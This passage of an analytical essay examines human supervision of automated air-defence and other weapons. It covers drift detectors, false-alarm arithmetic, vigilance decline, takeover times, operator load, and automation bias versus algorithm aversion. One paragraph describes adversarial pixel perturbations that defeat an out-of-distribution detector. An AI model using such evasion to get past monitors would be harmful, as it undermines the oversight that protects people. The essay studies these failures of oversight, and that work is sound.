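At that detector's actual alarm threshold, which was stricter, the alarm came an average of 326 steps after the drift began, when the flight had only 334 steps left from that point. Flights with no alarm were counted as 334. A different detector responded after 81 steps but was worse at telling abnormal moments from normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly overall, scoring an abnormal moment higher than a normal one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

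One remedy is to add up small deviations instead of judging each reading alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that track aggregate changes in the data over time. Suppose every reading runs half a standard deviation high, which would be unremarkable in any single reading. If the software subtracts an allowance of 0.25 from each deviation and adds up the rest, the total reaches 5 after 20 readings and can trigger an alarm. A detector of this type was not the best at finding drift in the spacecraft tests, although the method should suit drift well. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying operators when a system reaches the edge of its design domain, but note that the edge could be difficult to detect.

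An enemy can mislead a detector of unfamiliar images more badly than fog can. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) altered small photographs to mislead the detector, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. AUROC, their measure, is the chance that an unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50 out of 100. On one pair of image collections, a standard detector fell from 91 to below 1, meaning it almost always scored the familiar image as more unusual. Their hardened detector started lower, at 83, and fell to about 67 when the attack altered either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, and to 49 when it altered both. These attackers could compute the best change to every pixel, and an enemy who can only paint a vehicle or hang netting on it has less control. Even so, the results give no reason to rely on such a detector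 against someone who has studied it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms, because departures from the envelope are rare. Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 takes place outside the envelope, and that a detector catches 90% of these and gives a false alarm in 5% of the rest. In 100,000 engagements:

- 100 are outside the envelope, and the detector catches 90 of them (100 × 0.90).
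- 99,900 are inside it, and the detector gives a false alarm in 4,995 of them (99,900 × 0.05).

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. Catching every departure would raise this only to 100 of 5,095, which is still less than 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

An alarm from the detector still raises the probability that the weapon is outside its envelope from 0.1% to 1.8%, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. If the crew also had an independent check with the same error rates and acted only when both gave alarms, about 24% of the double alarms would be real. But the pair would miss 19 of the 100 departures instead of 10, and real monitors are seldom fully independent.

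The same detector can look far better in a laboratory if targets are more common there than in the field. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants searched for mines with an automated target recogniser that had two settings, each with an overall accuracy of 83%. The first gave false alarms on 12% of the scenes without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the second gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half of the scenes contained a mine, so 39 of every 45 alarms at the first setting were correct. If only 1 scene in 1,000 contained a mine, fewer than 1 in 150 alarms at that setting would be correct.

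With the detector in the main example, a crew that handled 20 engagements a day would get about one alarm a day and a real one about every eight weeks. Each alarm takes attention away from other tracks, and nearly every check finds nothing. Operators therefore learn to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Larwood and colleagues describe a related problem, in which operators who repeatedly fail to understand a machine's advice in time may start to ignore it without trying to understand it, or may follow it anyway.

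Ignoring the alarm can be reasonable, depending on the stakes. With about 55 false alarms for each real one, holding fire at every alarm makes sense only if a wrong engagement is at least 55 times as harmful as holding back a correct one. That may well be true over a quiet border crossed by airliners, but it is much less likely during a missile attack. The proportion of real alarms can also change. If the weapon moves to a new region where 1 engagement in 20 is outside the envelope, nearly half of the alarms are real, and a crew that spent months learning to dismiss them has the wrong habit.

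### How well people keep watch

When the machine gives no warning, or has given too many, the crew has to notice the problem unaided. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the study of this task to experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial, one small step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to report it. Watchers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

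Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Even if the watch changed every half-hour, much of the decline would therefore happen before the change. The size of the decline depends on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of professional air traffic controllers, cites an earlier finding of a 15% fall over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

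Researchers disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may still see the difference but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing hits with false alarms. For example, an operator might at first report 84% of real signals and give false alarms on 16% of other events, then an hour later report only 69% of real signals. If false alarms have also fallen, to 7%, the operator has become more cautious, but their ability to tell signals from other events, usually measured as d′, is almost unchanged at about 2.0. If false alarms are still at 16%, d′ has dropped to about 1.5, which means that this ability has declined.

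*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the decline in vigilance comes from people growing more cautious about reporting, driven by motivation and effort. If so, commanders could probably reduce it by making sure that nobody is penalized for an honest false report. Rest and shorter watches would matter more if perception itself were failing.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

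Mackworth's watchers knew that jumps would keep coming, but people who supervise a reliable machine may go months without seeing it fail. They start to check it less, which researchers call complacency. In an experiment that the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, so the other tasks were a large part of the problem.

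A less reliable machine can keep people more alert, but that doesn't justify building one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. At the other extreme, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. One such machine would run for more than 1,100 years, on average, before failing, so its operators can't learn from experience what a failure looks like.

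Laboratory volunteers lack a crew's training, and their mistakes harm nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four in real workplaces. Two of the four tested radar operators, with conflicting results. One found a decline after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft, but it was a brief report that didn't give the number of participants. The other mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators, too few to rule out a moderate one. It would therefore be wrong to apply Mackworth's percentages to an air-defence crew or to assume that training protects the crew.

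The evidence on complacency carries over somewhat better, since researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices. The 2003 Patriot shootings are also consistent with it. According to Armed Forces Journal, the general who then headed the Army's air defence branch was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The Army Research Laboratory team that looked into it found monitoring failures but was careful not to put too much blame on the crews. Attention is a limited remedy in any case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching a machine's errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability.

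### The Baltimore collision of 2024

Machine warnings and human attention can weaken at the same time, as they did in a 2024 collision in Baltimore involving an unarmed autonomous vessel. The US Coast Guard found that the vessel's anti-collision system was off for a test while a reduced crew kept watch.

With the system off, the people on watch had to do its work as well as their own, and there were fewer of them than usual. Suppose a warning system detects 90% of hazards and a full crew independently notices 70%. Together they miss 3% (0.10 × 0.30). Without the system, the full crew misses 30%, and a smaller crew that notices only half the hazards misses 50%. These rates are illustrative, and one collision isn't enough to estimate real ones, but the same reasoning applies when testers turn off a weapon's monitor. To compensate, they need more people on watch during the test or a wider safety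 distance.

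## How long a takeover needs and how long the weapon allows

A crew that notices a failure can still be too late to prevent the harm. The time it has begins with the first sign of failure and ends at the last moment when a command can still make a difference. Everything that the equipment and the people have to do must fit in between:

warning + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + control delay ≤ time available

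The warning time is how long the sensors and software take to display the sign or sound an alarm. The control delay is the time between the operator's command and the weapon's response. A crew can speed up only the four steps between these two. If a weapon allows 20 seconds and the warning time and control delay take up 8, the crew has 12, even if the manual lists 20.

### A missile over the horizon

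A warship defending itself against a low-flying missile may have very little time. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so the ship can't detect a missile just above the water until it comes over the horizon. By Pythagoras's theorem, the horizon seen from a height *h* is about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by making *R* a third larger than it really is. With heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, the formula becomes:

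distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away (4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6). The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The ship can't use all of this time, because its interceptor has to fly out and hit the missile at a safe distance. Suppose the interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away. If the captain also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, the first interceptor has to reach the missile farther out, say at 10 kilometres.

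| Missile speed | Time until impact | Latest launch to hit it at 2 km | Latest launch to hit it at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 82 s | 42 s |
| 900 m/s | 31 s | 25 s | 3 s |

Suppose the radar and software need 5 seconds to confirm the contact and display it, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice it, 10 to understand it, 4 to decide and 1 to press the control, and the launcher needs 2 seconds to respond. The total of 24 seconds leaves time for a second shot at the slower missile, but for the faster one it allows a single shot at close range, with one second to spare. Even a fully automatic ship could not take an early shot at the faster missile, because the radar, software and launcher alone take 7 seconds.

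A higher radar gives the crew more time, but not in proportion to its height. Doubling the height to 40 metres extends the range to about 35 kilometres, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the missile 235 kilometres away, more than four minutes' flight at the higher speed, if it can distinguish the missile from the radar echoes of the waves.

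The contact may also be a friendly helicopter that the software has misclassified as a missile. The time the crew has to stop the engagement depends partly on the software's design. Firing as soon as there is a firm track leaves most of the available time unused. Waiting until the last safe moment gives the crew the most time to check the contact, but leaves the ship no time for a second shot. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put the veto period in Patriot's automatic mode at about 15 seconds. They consider this too short to deal with the false targets that appear when Patriot batteries operate close together, or to find out by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

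### How quickly drivers take over

Many studies have measured takeovers in automated driving, where the car drives itself until it reaches a limit and then asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time was counted from the request, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

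Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. These are the average differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
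| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request come from five studies or fewer. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments with many repetitions may underestimate how long people would need in a rare emergency.

The first row of the table shows why 2.72 seconds should not be read as the time people need. Drivers with more time used it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the measurements reflect drivers' choices as well as their abilities. In an experiment reported by EE World, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

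Averages also hide the slow responses, which are the most likely to end in an accident. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). The original studies left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages too low, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results can't show what time budget would be safe. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed budget suits all drivers and situations. One set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only about 1.1 seconds.

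Slow responses can often make a crew late even when the weapon allows the average takeover time. Suppose a crew's takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases, with a median of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. The average is then 11.3 seconds, and a crew given exactly that long would be late in 40% of cases. With 15 seconds, it would still be late in 21%, and covering 99% of cases would take 32 seconds. In the product of four probabilities from the first section, a 15-second window would cap this crew's overall chance of success at 79%, however well it did at everything else.

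After taking over, a driver still needs time to steer around the obstacle. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 57 drivers each made nine takeovers, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. Manoeuvres were safest and most comfortable when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after consciously resuming control. But every driver had the same seven seconds, so only those who reacted within one or two seconds had that much time left, and they may have done better because they were more skilful. Denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and narrower margins.

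### Acting before understanding

People can take the controls long before they understand the situation. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove by hand, some watched the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over. Of the heavily distracted drivers, 90% looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8.

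However, 90% had looked at a mirror and the speedometer only after 12 to 15 seconds, up to 5 seconds later than drivers who had been in manual control throughout. Many of them therefore controlled the car for several seconds before checking what was behind it or how fast it was going. Even the drivers who had been watching the automation reacted later than those driving by hand.

A glance at a mirror doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested understanding more directly. In the study, 34 participants watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, each with four or six other cars. After each scene, they placed the cars on a view from above and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once the scenes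 lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, researchers gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning before a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot the danger as reliably as people who had been in control throughout. Other simulator studies cited by Lu and colleagues suggest that steering and speed may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle fully.

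These results matter for weapons because testing an abort button measures only the operator's first response. If operators press the button within three seconds of an alarm, the test shows that they can hear and react, but not that they could have told a friendly aircraft from a missile in that time.

### Performance after the automation fails

Automating more of a task tends to improve results while the machine works, but people then do worse when it fails. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against criticism in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

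The meta-analysis divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the machines by degree of automation, ranked the participants' results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across 16 experiments, the average tau between automation and routine performance was +0.51. Across the nine that made people do the task by hand after a breakdown, the average tau between automation and performance by hand was −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

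Six experiments compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action, and the pattern was much stronger in these. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. A likely explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and in Patriot's automatic mode the software makes that choice.

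Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and the method recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. It is therefore unclear how much expertise protects people, and it would be unwise to assume that a weapon crew is immune.

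How well a person takes over may depend on their state of mind as well as the machine's design. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) reports that participants did worse after a failure when they had trusted the automation more than they usually did, unless their trust was generally low, and that their workload made no difference.

### What carries over to weapons

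The order of events in these experiments probably carries over to weapons, because it depends on how people react rather than what they control. Operators will usually respond before they understand the situation, the slowest responses will be much slower than the average, and a busy display will slow people down as dense traffic does. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about driving simulators, which may correctly show which conditions slow drivers down even if response times differ on a real road.

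Takeover times measured in drivers do not apply directly to weapon operators, who may be faster at some steps and slower at others. An operator can veto an engagement with one command, which is quicker than steering and braking through a manoeuvre. A weapon display can also show a track's speed as a number, so the operator does not have to estimate it, which was the judgement that took Lu's participants the longest. But a driver can look through the windscreen, whereas an air-defence operator may have to call another unit to find out whether the display is right.

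Drivers in these experiments also had good reason to believe the alarm. Kuehn and colleagues programmed their car to make only correct takeover requests, and told the drivers so. When most alarms are false, as they can be for a weapon that rarely leaves its envelope, the operator first has to work out whether the alarm is real. A driver in doubt can usually brake, but an operator has no equally safe choice, since holding fire may let a missile through.

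The wait before a takeover is also very different for drivers and Patriot crews. In the 2025 experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and each driver knew it was coming. An American general described a Patriot crew's working day to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Driving studies can't show how much longer a takeover takes after such a wait, and vigilance research gives little reason to expect it to be shorter.

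A 15-second veto period therefore looks tight. Kuehn's distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to make their basic checks, and if an operator needed as long, at most three seconds would be left to decide. A crew already following the track when the software proposes to fire has a much better chance of deciding in time, because it already understands most of the situation.

### Several weapons at once

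An operator supervising several weapons has to divide the available time among them. If six engagements enter a 15-second veto period at the same time, the operator has an average of 2.5 seconds for each, less than the average driver took just to touch the controls.

Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment on how many weapons one person can handle. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew themselves but could receive new targets in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. These results don't justify giving an operator 12 drones in combat, because one new target every two minutes is slow compared with a mass attack.

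Queueing theory helps explain why performance can drop suddenly. Suppose that each weapon raises a question that needs a human answer once every five minutes on average, at random moments, and that each answer takes 20 seconds:

| Weapons | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the operator starts on a question |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 11 s |
| 12 | 80% | 40 s |
| 16 | 107% | Grows for as long as the pace continues |

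An operator supervising 12 weapons still has a fifth of their time free, but the average question waits much longer than Patriot's veto period before the operator looks at it. A test that measured only how busy operators were would miss this delay. Adding a second operator helps a great deal if the two can share the questions without confusion about who is handling which.

The same limit affects people who approve targets rather than watch weapons in flight. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the Ukrainian AI platform Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in camera footage, or more than one a minute. It doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate its targets. Checking each one for five minutes would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working full time. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve targets they can't properly re-examine, which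 would make their review a formality.

### Saturation attacks

Close supervision can lead to defeat when many missiles or drones arrive together. The Cipher Brief's article argues that more soldiers and civilians may die if a person must approve every interception than if a supervised system fires within fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone whose developers intend it to find and destroy Russian drones without approval for each one.

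The article gives no casualty figures, but a simple calculation supports the argument when attacks are large. Suppose that 20 drones attack within two minutes, an operator takes 15 seconds to approve each interception, and interceptors hit 90% of the time. The operator can approve eight interceptions, so about seven drones are destroyed and 13 get through. A system that engages all 20 by itself lets about two through. Three operators could in principle approve all 20 interceptions in time, so a larger crew would also help. However, an attacker can add cheap drones faster than a defender can add trained operators.

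On a day without an attack, the automatic system in this example has nothing to intercept but can still shoot down an airliner. The argument therefore supports automatic fire only during a raid. It also depends on the software still being able to tell targets apart at that pace, amid jamming, debris and friendly fighters taking off to help. If it can't, the weapon's mistakes may peak during the raid, when the crew has the least time to catch them.

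One reply is that people can exercise their judgement before the attack. For example, a commander could allow automatic fire only for the next hour, in one stretch of sky over the sea, and at objects flying below 1,000 metres at 150 to 250 kilometres per hour. Planners would have hours to check those limits against flight plans, instead of 15 seconds per target. The Cipher Brief's article similarly recommends that armed forces state, for each type of mission, where people are in control and what they give up for that control, and that they keep individual approval for slower, high-stakes decisions.

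Such limits depend on what the planners expected. A rescue helicopter flying low over the sea at 200 kilometres per hour would meet every condition in the example, and an enemy who learned the limits could send drones just outside them. Operators therefore still need time for the exceptions, and good limits can provide it. If 18 of the 20 tracks are clearly drones and the system handles them by itself, one operator has up to a minute for each of the two doubtful tracks, instead of six seconds for each of the 20.

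## Whether the person judges better than the machine

An operator who notices a problem in time still has to decide correctly whether to stop the engagement. Automation bias makes operators more likely to let a wrong engagement go ahead. The opposite mistake is to veto a valid engagement, which in air defence can let a missile hit the people the crew was protecting. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours relying on it.

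### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 20 wrong engagements lets 8 through, and one who catches 30% lets 14 through. If the reviewer also wrongly vetoes 5% of the 980 valid engagements, the force loses 49 of them. The table also shows results for a weapon that is operating outside its envelope and is wrong 20% of the time.

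| Proposals that are wrong | Reviewer catches | Wrong engagements stopped | Wrong engagements let through | Valid engagements vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| 2% | 30% | 6 | 14 | 49 |
| 20% | 60% | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 20% | 30% | 60 | 140 | 40 |

Inside the envelope, the better reviewer vetoes about four valid engagements for each wrong one stopped. The review is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong engagement does at least four times as much harm as the loss of a valid one. Outside the envelope, the same reviewer stops three wrong engagements for each valid one vetoed, but 80 of the 840 engagements that go ahead are wrong. This 9.5% error rate is nearly five times that of the weapon inside its envelope with no reviewer.

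A more suspicious reviewer catches more mistakes but also vetoes more valid engagements. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell wrong engagements from valid ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong engagements and vetoes 5% of the valid ones has a d′ of about 1.9. With the same d′ and more suspicion, that reviewer could catch 80% of the wrong ones while vetoing about 14.5% of the valid ones. Inside the envelope, the extra suspicion stops 4 more wrong engagements and blocks 93 more valid ones. Outside the envelope, it stops 40 more wrong ones and blocks 76 more valid ones. How suspicious a reviewer should be therefore depends on whether the weapon has left its envelope, which the reviewer may not know.

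Even if reviewers are equally good, more wrong targets get past them when more targets are proposed. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 2% of the targets were wrong in both cases and reviewers caught 60% of those, about one wrong target a year would get through in the human-led process, compared with 146 with the AI system.

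### When people follow wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people follow a machine whose advice is worthless. Before the task, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

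| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. This is possible because if a person is right 65% of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in 65% of those disagreements. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, which is closer to what a weapon operator sees.

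The participants had some reason to defer. They were relying on a fleeting memory, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and they did not know that the robot's advice was random, although it had introduced itself as fallible. In the laboratory experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained crews.

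A larger survey, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), used a task closer to air defence. 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

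Participants changed 23% of their answers. That figure includes changes for better and for worse, so it measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. The task was also very hard for the public, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5. People who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after advice from the AI, while those who got none right changed more than 25%.

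People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. Allowing for other differences, their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved their answers rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make operators trust it more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

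Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong identification in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When only the rounds in which it was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

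Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and courses on AI may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Five rounds are only a rough measure of skill, so adjusting for them may not remove the whole effect of skill. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Even so, the result is a good reason not to apply figures from the general public directly to soldiers.

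### When people reject correct advice

The best measurements of how often serving personnel accept a machine's false cues and reject its correct ones come from a search for threats on the seabed. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained in this work. As they searched sonar images, software circled possible targets, and they had to accept or reject each of these cues. When rested, they accepted about 27% of the false cues and rejected about 22% of the correct ones.

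At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 proposed engagements were wrong, reviewers would let only about 5 of them through, but they would also veto about 213 of the 980 valid ones. The comparison with sonar operators is loose, because they have up to three hours for a search and a weapon crew may have seconds. Still, it shows that people who catch most of a machine's mistakes can also reject many of its correct recommendations.

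The software didn't help the personnel find more targets either. They found 79.4% with it and 78.7% without it. Oversight can aim higher, for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where a person and machine together do better than either alone. As the personnel stayed awake for about 24 hours, their detection rate with the software held steady, but their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. A tired operator may therefore decide as well as before, but colleagues have less reason to rely on the operator's stated confidence.

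In another experiment, military participants were warier of a machine than of other people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. Its abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with two colleagues. He says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

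This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will always approve whatever an AI system proposes. It doesn't show that they judge its proposals well, because a person who approves fewer strikes of every kind will reject valid ones along with the mistakes. Evidence from actual operations is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders had decided to accept.

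Rejecting a machine's output can also kill the wrong people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that operators should distrust the machine would have made that mistake more likely.

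Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. Those percentages are probably too high. Their denominator matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people whose first answer was already correct and needed no change. This also makes the similarity between the two groups hard to interpret.

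The experiments may differ because people rely on a machine more when their own evidence is weak. Holbrook's participants could barely remember what they had seen, and they usually deferred to the machine. In experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants seemed confident in what they perceived directly, and AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to their decisions. This pattern is troubling for a weapon near the edge of its envelope, because fog or clutter that makes the operator unsure may also make the software wrong. The operator would then be most likely to defer when the machine is least reliable.

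### Shared errors and independent information

Armed forces often guard against bad decisions by requiring a second person's approval. How much this helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each reviewer catches 60% of the 20 wrong engagements, one reviewer alone would miss 8. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), or about 3.

But if both reviewers watch the same display, and six of the eight mistakes the first one missed look valid on it, the second can catch at most the other two. Adding the second reviewer also raises the number of valid engagements lost from 49 to about 96, if either reviewer can veto an engagement and their false vetoes are independent.

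A second officer at the same Patriot console would have seen the same false track that interference created before the loss of the F-18 in 2003. Independent information could have contradicted the track, for example from a radio call to the aircraft, a flight plan, or a different type of sensor that doesn't feed the same software. In the example above, such a source could in principle expose all eight mistakes. But getting an answer takes time, which a short veto period may not allow.

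Experiments on visual search support the value of being able to check a machine's advice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with boxes marking where a machine had supposedly found one. They did better than people without help even when the boxes were correct only half of the time, because they could see whether a box contained a T if they looked carefully. Similarly poor advice made Holbrook's participants perform worse because they had nothing to check the robot's answer against.

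Another way to get an independent opinion is to ask the person to decide before seeing the machine's answer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people used software to help them search medical images for signs of cancer. They missed 21% of the cancers when they used the software's cues to confirm a decision they had already made, compared with 32% when they used the cues interactively, without giving more false alarms. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may account for part of the gap.

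Deciding first isn't enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants did so and then abandoned most of the answers the robot disputed. It probably works better if the operator must also record the evidence for the first answer, such as the aircraft's altitude and its reply to a radio call, though neither study tested this. If the machine then disagrees, the operator can recheck that specific evidence.

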